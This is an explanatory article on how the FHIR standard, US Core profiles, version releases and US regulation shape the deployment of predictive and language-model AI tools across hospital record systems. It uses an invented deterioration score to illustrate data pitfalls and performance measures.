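# FHIR and the deployment of AI tools across hospital record systems

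## Hospital record systems and the AI tools that depend on them

A hospital's record system, or electronic health record (EHR), is the software that stores and displays its patient data. Other programs also need those data, including AI tools that estimate a patient's risk or draft a clinician's notes. Most commercial record systems now provide access to the data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that defines units of health data and a web interface for reading and writing them. If every hospital's data came in the same form, a tool built at one hospital should run at others. How far this is true depends on which differences between hospitals a shared data model removes, and which it leaves in place or hides.

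### What a record system holds, and what sits beside it

Over 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US had a certified electronic health record system in 2024, according to the federal statistics page *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*. Fifteen years earlier, fewer than 10% of hospitals documented care in a fully electronic system. The US government's short guide *Electronic Health Records* lists what such a system contains: billing data, demographics, progress notes, vital signs, medical histories, diagnoses, medications, immunisation dates, allergies, radiology images and test results. Some of this information is stored in defined fields, such as date of birth or heart rate, but much of it is free text.

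Much of the data in the record comes from other software. Laboratory, pharmacy, cardiology and radiology systems "typically sit apart" from the core of the record, according to *Ancillary Systems*, a page from Epic, the largest US vendor. A hospital may buy them from Epic or from another vendor. They are separate partly because hospital departments began buying their own small computers in the 1960s and 1970s, often with different operating systems and even different programming languages.

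Hospital record systems are also divided because departments do different work. A laboratory has to track specimens, manage stock, run instruments and show regulators that it complies with the rules, and *Informatics applied to cytology* includes most of these among the functions of a laboratory information system. A pharmacy needs software for safe dispensing. Radiologists keep images in one archive and text reports in another system, and often have a third for mammography, which has its own quality law in the United States. *Integrating pathology and radiology disciplines* describes similar divisions in pathology, where a department may have one system for tissue specimens, another for blood and other fluids, and possibly a third for images.

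Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A creatinine result on a doctor's screen has usually passed from an analyser to the laboratory's software and then to the record system. At each step somebody chose a name, a code and a unit for it, and staff at other hospitals made those choices separately.

### How data moved before FHIR

HL7 version 2, a messaging standard, is the oldest of the common standards and still the most heavily used. Its publisher, Health Level Seven (HL7), the standards body that later produced FHIR, reported in 2024 that 95% of US healthcare organisations were using it. *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial*, from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), illustrates it with a blood sodium result. The message is four lines of text, with vertical bars between the fields. The first line names the sender and the type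 of message, the second identifies the patient, the third describes the order and the fourth gives the result, 142 mmol/L, with a normal range of 135 to 145. The test is identified as 2951-2, its code in LOINC, a shared list of codes for laboratory tests and other observations.

Version 2 fixes the order and structure of these lines but makes some of them optional, and the two parties must agree on how to transmit the message and which code lists to use. This is manageable within one organisation, but exchange between many organisations requires a new agreement, and often a customised implementation, for each new partner.

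HL7 developed the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA) for whole documents, such as discharge summaries. According to HL7's *CDA* page, it carries patient summaries and other documents "millions of times each day". A CDA document has a header, which identifies it, and a body. The body may be just a PDF, or it may have labelled sections that a program can find. Those sections may also contain coded entries, such as a diagnosis from SNOMED CT, a large list of codes for clinical findings. NLM presents this flexibility as a strength because an institution can start at whatever level it is ready for. But it also means that two hospitals can both exchange valid CDA documents while one sends coded diagnoses and the other sends a page that only a person can read. HL7's Consolidated CDA guide narrowed the choices for common documents such as patient summaries.

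Programmers filled gaps in the standards with custom interfaces, each connecting one system to another. The number of possible interfaces grows quickly, with up to 45 for ten systems, and each one needs maintenance. *"Meaningful use" of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories* warns that connecting a laboratory system to a record system is not "plug and play", and notes that US regulations hold the laboratory responsible for making sure results arrive accurately. A hospital therefore has good reason to be cautious about changing an interface that works, even when a newer standard is available.

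### Agreement on format and agreement on meaning

Two systems have structural interoperability when each can parse the data the other sends, and semantic interoperability when both interpret that data in the same way. NLM illustrates semantic interoperability with haemoglobin A1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, which both systems must define identically.

One laboratory may report a patient's A1c as 7.0 per cent while another reports the same patient's as 53 millimoles per mole. Both messages are well formed and both results are correct, but a program that reads only the numbers will flag one of the results as impossible.

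A careful programmer can catch that difference by reading the units. Ionescu, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Interoperability in Healthcare*, are more worried about differences that are harder to see. Clinicians vary in how they use medical terms, and a rigid structure loses the context that would let a reader tell one usage from another. They also note that vendors kept defining their own information models for the same concepts after standards arrived. In their account, the standards largely solved the problem of connecting systems but did not settle what the data means. That seems right for version 2 and CDA. They also include FHIR, which is harder to support because FHIR defines its data in more detail than a CDA document with a PDF inside it.

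### Two kinds of AI tool

A predictive model takes data about a patient and returns a classification or a number, usually the risk of an event such as sepsis, a fall, or readmission after discharge. Many such models read a modest set of structured fields, which makes them easy to supply with data. It is also easy to supply incorrect data without noticing, because a model given creatinine in the wrong unit will still return a plausible risk.

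The other kind of tool runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. It can read free text as well as structured fields, and it can write text, answer questions or take actions. Vendors are now building these tools into record systems. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an agent that lets nurses search the record by voice, get summaries and chart at the bedside. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports five health-system leaders' reactions to a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic's record system. Searching and summarising only require the tool to read the record, but charting adds to it, so a charting mistake enters the information that later clinicians and models rely on.

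The best national figures on AI tools in hospital record systems come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses this survey and reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI integrated with the record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The share was 90% among hospitals using the market-leading record system and 50% among all others. It was 86% for members of multi-hospital systems and 37% for independent hospitals.

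Generative AI, which includes the language-model tools, has since overtaken predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used some AI, 77% generative and 69% predictive, counting tools whether or not they connected to the record system. The paper says generative use more than doubled in a year, but it compares the 77% with a 2024 figure of 31.5% that covered only tools integrated with the record system (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). The 2025 figure for integrated tools is 61%, so integrated use nearly doubled.

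The 2025 data also put *integrated* predictive AI at only 57%, which looks like a sharp fall from 71% and probably isn't one. Chang and colleagues dropped hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. That accounts for only a few points, since the categories that Everson and colleagues used for 2024, with nearly the whole sample in the denominator, still add up to about 68%. The rest may come from the questionnaire, which in 2025 asked separately about AI outside the record system. (About half of hospitals answer the survey in any year, one person answers for each, and the researchers weight the replies to represent the country. The figures show which hospitals report having a tool. They don't show how often anyone looks at its output.)

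The most common use of AI in 2025, at 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Predicting inpatients' risks or the course of their illness came next, at 70%. About a third used AI to write discharge summaries, and about a third used it to summarise charts for handovers between nurses.

Who built an AI tool matters to anyone who wants to move it to another record system. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their record-system vendor, 68% from another company and 55% from their own staff. For generative AI, the figures were 85% for other companies and 61% for the record-system vendor. Richwine and colleagues suggest that other companies lead in generative AI because many of these tools don't need structured data from the record. This explanation fits an AI scribe, which works mainly from a recording, better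 than a tool that has to find a patient's creatinine result from last week.

### Three moves, and an example

Any of these tools may have to keep working through three kinds of change. Another hospital may adopt it, which changes the patients, clinical habits and software all at once. The tool's current hospital may switch to another vendor's record system, so that the patients stay the same but the data reach the tool by a new route. Or the vendor may release a new version of the interface and change nothing else.

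In this invented example, data scientists at Hospital A have built a deterioration score from a patient's age and latest heart rate, creatinine and lactate (a substance that rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and for other reasons). The model multiplies each input by a weight it learned from Hospital A's past patients, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It runs every hour for every patient on the wards and alerts a nurse when the probability reaches 10%. Hospital B, which has a different vendor's record system and its own laboratory software, wants to use the model.

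To know whether the score works, either hospital needs some measures of performance. Suppose Hospital A checks one score for each of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 go on to deteriorate:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Did not deteriorate | 100 | 850 | 950 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients who deteriorated for whom the model raised an alert (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of patients who did not deteriorate for whom it raised no alert (850 of 950, or about 89%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that were correct (40 of 140, or about 29%).

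Of these measures, positive predictive value affects nurses most directly, and it depends heavily on how common deterioration is. If only 20 in 1,000 patients deteriorate at Hospital B, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity will give about 16 correct alerts and 103 false ones for every 1,000 patients. Its positive predictive value drops to about 13%.

Unlike the other three measures, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

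AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients but not its *calibration*, which is whether its probabilities are accurate. If the model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk should deteriorate. Suppose the score is well calibrated at Hospital A, and then a data fault halves every probability it produces. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the patients hasn't changed, but a patient who would have scored 18% now scores 9%, and the nurse gets no alert.

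## What FHIR specifies and what it leaves open

To run Hospital A's deterioration score, a program at Hospital B has to get the four inputs from a record system that the score's developers have never worked with. FHIR standardises the request and the structure of the reply but is much less strict about what the reply must contain.

### Resources, references and data types

FHIR divides health data into *resources*, units with defined fields. A Patient resource holds a person's name, date of birth and other administrative details. A MedicationRequest holds an order for a drug, a Condition holds a diagnosis, and an Observation holds a measurement or a simple finding. Three of the score's inputs (heart rate, creatinine and lactate) are therefore Observations. According to HL7's *Resource Observation*, most Observations are a name and a value with some details attached.

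An Observation's subject field contains a reference to the patient, such as Patient/8213. The Observation has no field for the date of birth, so a program that needs the patient's age follows the reference and reads the date there. The Observation can also reference the hospital stay, the doctor's order, the blood sample or the person responsible for the result. When a laboratory reports several tests together, a DiagnosticReport resource holds references to the individual Observations.

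The 8213 in Patient/8213 is the resource's id. MediRecords, an Australian record-system vendor, notes in its FHIR guide that this id never changes once assigned. But it applies only to a single server, so the same person will have a different id at another hospital.

Every field has a data type. A *Reference* is the type just described. A *CodeableConcept* expresses an idea as one or more codes, each with the name of its code system, and can add free text. HL7's example is a negative chlamydia test, which carries both SNOMED CT's code for "negative" and the laboratory's own code, NEG. A receiving system can use whichever code it supports. In another HL7 example, the code means "other substance" and the text reads "Other: Blue pills I found under my couch". The type also allows text without a code, and HL7 tells senders to use text alone when no code fits.

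A *Quantity* holds a number, a unit for people to read and a coded unit for programs, usually from UCUM (the Unified Code for Units of Measure). It can also hold a comparator, for results outside the range an instrument can measure. If a laboratory's instrument cannot measure below 2.0 mmol/L, for example, the laboratory sends a lower result as 2.0 with the comparator "<". A program that reads only the number will record exactly 2.0, which for lactate turns a normal result into a borderline one.

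### Requesting data from a server

FHIR uses ordinary web operations. To read a resource, a program requests its address, such as [base]/Observation/551, where [base] is the address of the hospital's FHIR server. To create a resource, the program sends it without an id, and the server assigns one. To update a resource, the program sends a complete new version to the existing address.

Searching is the operation that the deterioration score needs most. This query asks for one patient's recent creatinine results:

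`GET [base]/Observation?patient=8213&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-12-04`

LOINC code 2160-0 stands for creatinine in serum or plasma, measured as mass per volume, and "ge" means on or after the date that follows. The server replies with a Bundle, a resource that contains all the matches, if there are any. FHIR also defines a lastn operation, which returns only the most recent observations and would suit the score well, but servers do not have to offer it.

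A program can search more broadly by requesting everything in the laboratory category. Elation Health's *USCDI Laboratory Results Observation*, a help page from a US vendor, lists a search by patient and category among those its server must support. This search does not require knowing the right LOINC code, but HL7's *US Core Laboratory Result Observation Profile* warns that categories are "somewhat subjective" and that the sender's may not match what the client expects. It suggests searching by specific codes or filtering the results afterwards. However, a laboratory that reports creatinine in moles uses a different LOINC code, so the code query above would miss its results.

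No server supports every resource and every kind of search, so each one publishes a *CapabilityStatement*, a resource that lists the FHIR release, resources, operations and search parameters that the server supports. Without one, claims of conformance to FHIR "have little meaning", according to HL7's *Conformance Rules*, because nobody can test them. Under the same rules, two conforming applications may still be unable to work together if they use the optional features differently. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* therefore tells clients to use the operations and search parameters that the server has declared.

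Hospital B's programmers can therefore begin by requesting the server's CapabilityStatement from its standard address, [base]/metadata. It shows whether the server can search Observations by code, but not how many of the hospital's creatinine results have a LOINC code to search for.

### One creatinine result, field by field

Suppose a nurse at Hospital B takes blood from patient 8213 at 6.10 am, and the laboratory releases a creatinine result of 1.8 mg/dL at 7.02 am. The table shows the main fields of the resulting Observation and compares the base standard in R4, the release in general use, with version 9.0.0 of US Core, the main US set of constraints on FHIR.

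| Field | Content | Base standard (R4) | US Core laboratory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | final | Required | Required |
| category | laboratory | Optional | Required |
| code | 2160-0, from LOINC | Required, from any code system | Required, from LOINC if a code fits |
| subject | Patient/8213 | Optional | Required |
| effective (time) | 4 December 2026, 06:10 | Optional | Must support |
| issued | 4 December 2026, 07:02 | Optional | Optional |
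| value | 1.8 mg/dL, unit coded in UCUM | Optional | Must support, with a reason if absent |
| referenceRange | 0.6 to 1.2 mg/dL | Optional | Must support |
| specimen | Reference to the blood sample | Optional | Must support |

The base standard requires an Observation to have only a status and a code, so one could conform while reporting a final creatinine result with no patient, no time and no number. The other elements are optional because the resource has to cover many kinds of record. An Observation can describe a device or a location instead of a patient, serve as the heading of a panel of tests with no value of its own, or record that the laboratory rejected the sample.

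Nor does the base standard insist on LOINC. FHIR uses the word *binding* for the link between a field and a list of codes, and HL7's *BindingStrength* defines four strengths:

- **Required:** the code must come from the list.
- **Extensible:** the code must come from the list if any code there fits. If none does, the sender may use another code, or text where the data type allows it.
- **Preferred:** HL7 encourages senders to use the list, but they can conform without it.
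- **Example:** the list only illustrates the kind of code that belongs in the field.

In the base FHIR standard, the status field of an Observation has a required binding, so every conforming server uses the same set of status codes, such as "final". The code field, which identifies the test, has only an example binding to LOINC. A hospital laboratory could therefore identify its creatinine test as CREAT-S, a code from its own list, and still conform. HL7's notes on Observation recommend LOINC, but the binding does not require it.

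The *effective* time is when the value was true of the patient, which for a blood sample is normally the time of collection. The *issued* time is when the result became available, typically after somebody had checked it. The deterioration score's 7 o'clock run could not have used this creatinine result because the laboratory did not release it until 7:02. A data scientist who reconstructs old runs from the effective times alone will give the model results that were not yet available.

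Laboratory tests are the easy case, because the test is clearly the code and the result is clearly the value. For findings from a physical examination HL7 lists four reasonable ways to record the same fact, here that a patient's abdomen is tender:

| Code | Value |
|---|---|
| Examination | Abdomen tender |
| Abdominal examination | Tenderness |
| Abdominal tenderness | True |
| Abdominal tenderness | (none) |

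In the last row, a missing value means the patient *has* the finding, but in a creatinine Observation it means there is no result. A program written for one pattern will miss or misread the others. HL7 acknowledges that free use of all four patterns is "a major challenge" for comparing data and interpreting it safely. The base standard leaves the choice to national bodies and other organisations.

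### Profiles and what US Core adds

Implementers use *profiles* to settle what FHIR leaves open. A profile is a published set of constraints on a resource. It can make an optional field compulsory, strengthen a binding or forbid a field. An *implementation guide* packages profiles with code lists and instructions for one country or one use. US Core is such a guide, and US certification rules give vendors a strong reason to follow it.

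For a laboratory result, US Core requires the patient and the category. It also requires a value or a reason the value is missing, unless the Observation groups others or reports its results in components. US Core strengthens the LOINC binding from example to extensible. Because LOINC has codes for creatinine, Hospital B must now send one, though it may also include its local code, CREAT-S.

These constraints close the largest gaps, but software cannot check all of them. Under an extensible binding, someone has to judge whether any code on the list fits, and HL7's definition says this depends on "human review". If an unusual test arrives with only a local code, the receiving program cannot determine whether the laboratory found no suitable LOINC code or never looked for one. A required binding is much easier to check. Where US Core has one, HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* says at least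 one code must come from the list and text alone is not valid.

The rule for units has a similar gap. US Core requires UCUM only for coded units, and the formal test passes any Quantity that names no code system for its unit, so a creatinine result with its unit given only as text can pass. The rule for times requires a date but not an hour, so the data may not show which of two results from the same day is later. This matters for scores that use the latest value.

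Several fields in the table are labelled "must support". HL7's *Must Support* says that a server must be capable of filling such a field when it answers a query, and a client must be able to process it without failing. The label does not guarantee that the field will contain data. If Hospital B's laboratory has never sent reference ranges to the record system, the server can return none and still conform. By contrast, HL7 expects a compulsory field to contain data almost always, and its guide explains what to send in the rare cases when the data are missing.

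Under the same guide, when a server has no data for an optional field and does not know why, it leaves the field out. The client must then conclude that the data are not in the server's system. It cannot conclude that nobody took the measurement, because the result may exist in the laboratory's software or on paper. If the server knows why the data are missing, it should send the reason.

Some US Core rules require more of the client than of the server. A server can mark a medication order as second-hand information with either a true-or-false field or a reference to the source. It has to support only one of these, but the client has to handle both. A client must also accept laboratory results as quantities, codes or text. A creatinine result that reads "haemolysed, please repeat" can therefore conform to the profile, and the deterioration score's developers have to decide what the model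 should do with it. These "must support" rules concern reading data, and US Core treats writing and updating separately.

The *FHIR CI-Build*, HL7's working copy of the standard, explains that the base resource definitions contain no "must support" labels because HL7 wants them to be independent of any particular setting. Each implementation guide applies its own labels, which change between versions. In version 6.1.0 of HL7's *US Core Laboratory Result Observation Profile*, the reference range, the high-or-low interpretation and the link to the hospital stay had no such label, but all three have it in version 9.0.0. The newer version also lets a laboratory result describe a group, device or location, whereas the older one allowed only a patient. A statement that a server conforms to US Core is therefore incomplete without a version number.

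### Fields that change the meaning of the rest

A program can usually skip a field it does not need. If the deterioration score ignores the specimen reference, it loses some detail but the creatinine is still 1.8. But a few fields, which FHIR calls *modifier elements*, can reverse the meaning of the data around them. HL7's *Conformance Rules* gives status as a typical example.

HL7 defines the status "entered-in-error" as marking a record that should never have existed, although people may have made real decisions based on it. Suppose a staff member files another patient's creatinine of 6.4 mg/dL under patient 8213, notices the mistake and changes the status to entered-in-error. The code, time and number can all remain in the resource. If the score uses only those fields, it will wrongly indicate that the patient's kidneys have failed since the morning, and it may send a nurse to the bedside.

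A program that accepts only results with the status "final" will discard corrected values, because the status becomes "amended" or "corrected" when a laboratory changes a final result. The program may then fall back on an older value. Developers have to decide how to handle each status, including "preliminary", since preliminary results may be useful for a score meant to catch rapid deterioration.

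A FHIR allergy record has a status field, which can be set to "refuted" to show that somebody has ruled the allergy out. An earlier release of HL7's *Conformance Rules* uses this case to explain why software cannot safely ignore the status. A tool that reads only the name of the substance will treat a refuted penicillin allergy as a real one and warn a doctor against penicillin.

Orders can have a doNotPerform flag. When it is true, a MedicationRequest for ibuprofen is an instruction not to give ibuprofen, perhaps because the patient's kidneys are failing. A program that builds a medication list using only drug names and dates would list the ibuprofen as a current drug. A language model given this list without the flag could repeat the mistake in a summary, and the doctor reading it would have no sign that anything was missing.

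Profile authors can also create modifiers. FHIR keeps these in a separate field called modifierExtension, so that a program can detect one even if it cannot interpret it. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to converting FHIR data for research, gives the example of an "anti-prescription", which records that a patient must not receive a drug. It also mentions flags for unreliable measurements and for people whom staff should not contact. The safe response to an unfamiliar modifier is to set the resource aside for a person to examine. But data pipelines often copy a few named fields into a table and drop the rest, including the modifier.

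Te Whatu Ora, New Zealand's public health agency, avoids this danger in one of its Observation profiles by forbidding modifier extensions. Receivers then don't have to check for these extensions, but they still have to read the status.

### A small core with extensions

HL7 designed each resource around the data that most systems already record. MITRE's *FHIR from 10,000 Feet*, an introduction from a US non-profit research organisation, describes the resources as covering most uses, with extensions for when more is needed. An *extension* is an additional field with a separately published definition. US Core, for example, uses extensions to add race, ethnicity and tribal affiliation to the Patient resource. US regulators want these fields, but other countries classify people differently or do not record such information.

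The main argument for this design is that a complete model would be very hard to use. Cardiologists, midwives and public health officers each want to record details that the others never need. If the Observation resource contained all of them, every developer would have to search hundreds of fields for the few that matter, and nearly all would be empty in any given result. With a small core, a program can read the patient, test, value and time from a server whose extensions it has never seen. It can safely ignore ordinary extensions because anything that changes the meaning has to go in the separate modifier field.

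Critics of the design complain that profiles multiply. Other groups add back what HL7 left out of the core, each in its own way. In the United States alone, a laboratory result has at least four profiles. One is US Core's. HL7's *QI-Core Laboratory Result Observation Profile* is for people who write quality measures, as is the *US Quality Core Laboratory Result Observation Profile*, an early version from ONC, the government's health IT office. HL7's *USPublicHealthLaboratoryResultObservationProfile* builds on US Core and adds "must support" to the specimen field, though US Core's own profile now marks that field the same way.

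How much this matters depends on how the profiles relate to each other. The public health profile only adds constraints to US Core's, so a program that can read a US Core creatinine result can read the public health one without changes. Profiles from different countries may share much less. New Zealand's Observation profile, published by Te Whatu Ora, requires a business identifier, a number that people use to track the result outside the FHIR server. US Core does not, so a valid US result can fail the New Zealand profile. The New Zealand profile also includes LOINC codes only as examples, so a valid New Zealand result may lack the code that a US tool searches for.

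FHIR's small core suits the deterioration score, whose inputs are all common data. It is less useful for a tool that needs the details of a cancer's stage or a ventilator's settings, because those are more likely to be in extensions or specialised profiles, and the next hospital may not use the same ones.

### openEHR and OMOP

*openEHR*, another shared data model that often appears in discussions of FHIR, was designed for a different purpose. It is a set of specifications for storing clinical records. Its models, called archetypes, aim to cover everything that anyone might want to record about a subject, and each organisation selects the parts it needs. The *Action Archetype* for procedures, for example, covers planning, scheduling, performing, suspending, cancelling and completing a procedure, and applies to anything from inserting a cannula to complex surgery. More specialised archetypes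 can fit inside it. FHIR's designers instead started with what most systems share and left others to add to it. A hospital can use both, with openEHR for storage and a FHIR interface for outside programs.

*OMOP* (named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) is a data model for research databases. Each participating hospital copies its records into tables with the same structure and translates its local codes into a standard vocabulary, so researchers can run one query at many hospitals. OMOP works well for developing an AI model on years of past data, but much less well for computing a score every hour, because hospitals usually refresh research databases in batches.

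Converting FHIR data to OMOP also forces decisions that FHIR lets people postpone. In OMOP, a creatinine result becomes a row in a measurement table that has no column for status, so whoever writes the conversion must first remove results marked entered-in-error. If they forget, a creatinine of 6.4 filed under the wrong patient becomes an ordinary row, and a researcher who looks only at the table cannot tell that the result was withdrawn.

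### R4, R5 and R6

HL7 has published FHIR in numbered releases since 2014 and gives each part of a release a status. *Normative* parts have passed a formal vote and are stable. *Trial-use* parts may change in later releases in ways that break existing software. HL7 warns that *draft* parts are risky to implement. Before a part becomes normative, HL7 also grades its maturity from 0 to 5. To reach level 5, a part must, among other things, have been used in at least five independent production systems in more than one country.

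R4 was the first release with normative content, which included the Patient and Observation resources. Its current version, 4.0.1, dates from October 2019. *FHIR Versions* (2026), a guide to choosing between the releases, calls R4 the "industry default".

R5 followed in March 2023. *FHIR R4 / R5 / R6* (Grieve, 2023) lists a complete reworking of subscriptions among its main changes. Subscriptions let a server notify a program when data change, so the program does not have to keep checking. The Observation resource changed little. It kept the same two compulsory fields and gained some optional ones, including one for the earlier result that triggered a test (HL7, *Resource Observation*, R5). According to HL7's *R6 Ballot (1st Draft)*, HL7 did not submit R5 to the American National Standards Institute for approval as a normative standard, so approval of R5's new content had to wait for R6.

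Most US hospitals will probably never use R5. According to MITRE's *FHIR Versions* (2026), US Core will go straight from R4 to R6 and will not support R6 before its eleventh version, due in 2028 at the earliest. Regulators and vendors will need more time after that, so MITRE expects R4 to remain the main US release through 2030. Both R4 and R5 remain options in Europe, where HL7 Europe (2026) put versions of its basic guides for each release to a vote in January 2026.

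R6 is still not final in December 2026. HL7 held three draft ballots, which are rounds of comment and voting, and planned a full ballot for January 2026. HL7's *R6 Ballot (3rd Draft)* described the full ballot as a mixture of normative and trial-use material. Before that ballot opened, HL7 moved the immature resources into separate guides and proposed the rest as normative.

HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* followed in 2026. In it, all the content that software implements has normative status, which means that later releases may not make breaking changes to it once the ballot process is complete. HL7 says that another ballot is certain, but hopes it will not have to cover the whole standard again. Until R6 is final, R5 remains the current published release.

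FHIR's stability rules for normative content protect the names, locations and meanings of existing fields, but they allow new optional fields and, in many lists, new codes. The R6 version of Observation, for example, adds an optional "organizer" element to identify Observations that only group other results. The status list in HL7's development version includes "cannot-be-obtained", which R4 does not have. A program with a fixed list of R4 statuses needs a safe way to handle statuses outside that list.

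R6 is not allowed to break anything that was normative in R4, including the basic fields of a creatinine Observation, but it can make breaking changes to the rest. The comparison with R4 in the *FHIR CI-Build*, HL7's working copy, shows that the structure for drug doses loses its fields for the sequence of instructions and the maximum dose per period. A tool that checks prescriptions against a daily maximum would have to find that information elsewhere.

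## Why most record-system vendors support FHIR

HL7 publishes FHIR but cannot require anyone to use it. Even so, 84% of US hospitals had a certified FHIR interface in 2019, and 93% did in 2024. Vendors' reasons for supporting FHIR matter to Hospital B because a vendor that does so mainly to meet a legal requirement may do no more than the law requires.

The 2019 figure is more surprising because US certification rules did not require FHIR until 2020. The vendors serving most hospitals had therefore chosen the standard before it was required.

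### A free specification built on web methods

Grahame Grieve, an Australian software architect, began drafting FHIR in 2011. HL7 had already spent many years on version 3 of its messaging standard, which was so complicated that few US vendors adopted it. Grieve based FHIR on methods that ordinary web companies use. A FHIR server usually replies to requests in JSON, a text format that nearly every programming language can read. A programmer who has never worked in a hospital can learn to fetch a creatinine result in an afternoon, though learning when not to trust the result takes longer.

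HL7 also charges no licence fee for FHIR and lets vendors copy the specification into their own manuals. Programmers have since written free software libraries for it and set up public test servers, so a small vendor does not have to build everything itself.

Low cost made it feasible for vendors to adopt FHIR, but it doesn't explain why they would want to. Most already had working version 2 interfaces, and an interface that any web programmer can use makes it easier for a competitor's product to reach the data.

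### The Argonaut Project

In 2014 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, called for record systems to open their data to other software through public APIs. That December, several large vendors and hospital groups started the Argonaut Project with HL7. The vendors included Epic, Cerner (now Oracle Health), MEDITECH, athenahealth and McKesson, and the hospital groups included Mayo Clinic and Intermountain.

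Argonaut's members needed to agree on a common subset of FHIR because two servers could both conform to the standard and still return different fields and codes and support different searches. They agreed on which data to offer first, which fields to fill, which searches a server must answer and how an app would obtain permission. Their guide required each laboratory result to include a patient, the laboratory category and, where available, a LOINC code. Members then tested their software against each other's.

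US Core grew out of this guide and is the main reason a query for creatinine looks much the same on an Epic server as on an Oracle Health server.

Besides earning goodwill, vendors that adopted a shared guide avoided negotiating a separate interface with every app maker. They could probably also see that regulators would eventually require some kind of interface, and a guide that vendors had written and tested was a good candidate for the rule. But an agreement among competitors tends to cover only what all of them can already do. Argonaut started with read-only access to data that every large vendor held, and US certification still requires roughly the same thing.

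### Demand from customers and app makers

In January 2018 Apple announced that patients of about a dozen US health systems could download their records to an iPhone. The feature used FHIR interfaces that followed Argonaut's guide. Apple was unlikely to write a separate connection for each record system, so a vendor without such an interface would have had to tell its hospital customers that their patients couldn't use the feature. Later that year Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies publicly committed to open health data standards, including FHIR.

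Federal agencies add to the demand. The Trump administration has a data-sharing initiative with 60 companies, including Epic and Google. Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability* calls the initiative's goal worthy but its plan "light on details". The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In June 2026 it created an office for health technology, and one of the office's groups leads the agency's work on data exchange.

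However, customer demand puts less pressure on vendors than it seems to. The quality of a record system's data interface is rarely the main reason a hospital chooses it. Once a hospital has installed a system, switching is so slow and expensive that the vendor is unlikely to lose the hospital over missing data. Vendors also sell their own AI tools, so the developers of Hospital A's deterioration score may be asking for data from a company that sells a rival score.

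Vendors have different incentives for supporting patients' apps and outside clinical tools. They lose little business when patients download their own results, but they might lose a sale if another company's tool can read the ward's data every hour and show nurses alerts.

### What US law requires of the interface

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, made it a condition of federal certification that record-system developers publish APIs that let other software use health information "without special effort". Congress left the technical detail to ONC and did not name FHIR in the act.

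Certification rules from 2015 already required an interface, and hospitals needed products that met those rules for Medicare's programme from 2019, but each vendor could choose its own format. The law gave vendors a reason to build an interface by 2019, and Argonaut's guide gave them a tested design for one. Both seem to have contributed to the 84%.

Most record-system vendors support FHIR because ONC's 2020 rule required certified interfaces to use FHIR R4 with US Core. The rule also required SMART on FHIR, the rules for launching and authorising outside applications, and Bulk Data, the FHIR method for exporting many patients' records at once. Vendors had until the end of 2022 to comply. The requirement covers only reading data. It appears in the regulations as § 170.315(g)(10), "Standardized API for patient and population services", and vendors' documents often call it "g10".

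A later ONC rule, HTI-1, updated the data that the interface must offer. Certified products now have to use version 6.1.0 of US Core to support version 3 of USCDI (United States Core Data for Interoperability), the government's list of data that certified software must be able to share. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a developer seeking certification cannot pick which classes of data to support. The deadline was 1 January 2026, but ASTP/ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* in effect gave vendors until 28 February (ASTP/ONC was ONC's name at the time). HTI-1 also requires that the software be able to cut off an app's access within an hour of a patient's request to withdraw permission, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule Overview and Key Dates* (2024).

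Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to meet the requirements of Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program. A hospital that fails to meet them gets a smaller annual increase in its Medicare payments, which puts pressure on vendors to get certified.

The 2020 rule probably did more to make large vendors' versions of FHIR alike than to spread FHIR among them. It also reached smaller vendors that had taken no part in Argonaut. Someone moving an AI tool between hospitals now deals with vendors that must support the same FHIR release, profiles and authorisation method.

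### The ban on information blocking

A vendor could meet every technical requirement and still make its interface hard to use through high fees, restrictive contracts or long delays, so the Cures Act also bans *information blocking*. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* defines this as a practice that will probably hinder or stop people from obtaining, sharing or using electronic health data, or seriously discourage them from trying. The ban exempts practices that the law requires or that meet one of ONC's published exceptions.

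The ban on information blocking applies to healthcare providers, developers of certified software, and the networks that carry records between organisations. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's overview, *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026), the test of intent is stricter for developers and networks. They are liable if they know, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with access. A provider is liable only if it knows that the practice is both likely to interfere with access and unreasonable.

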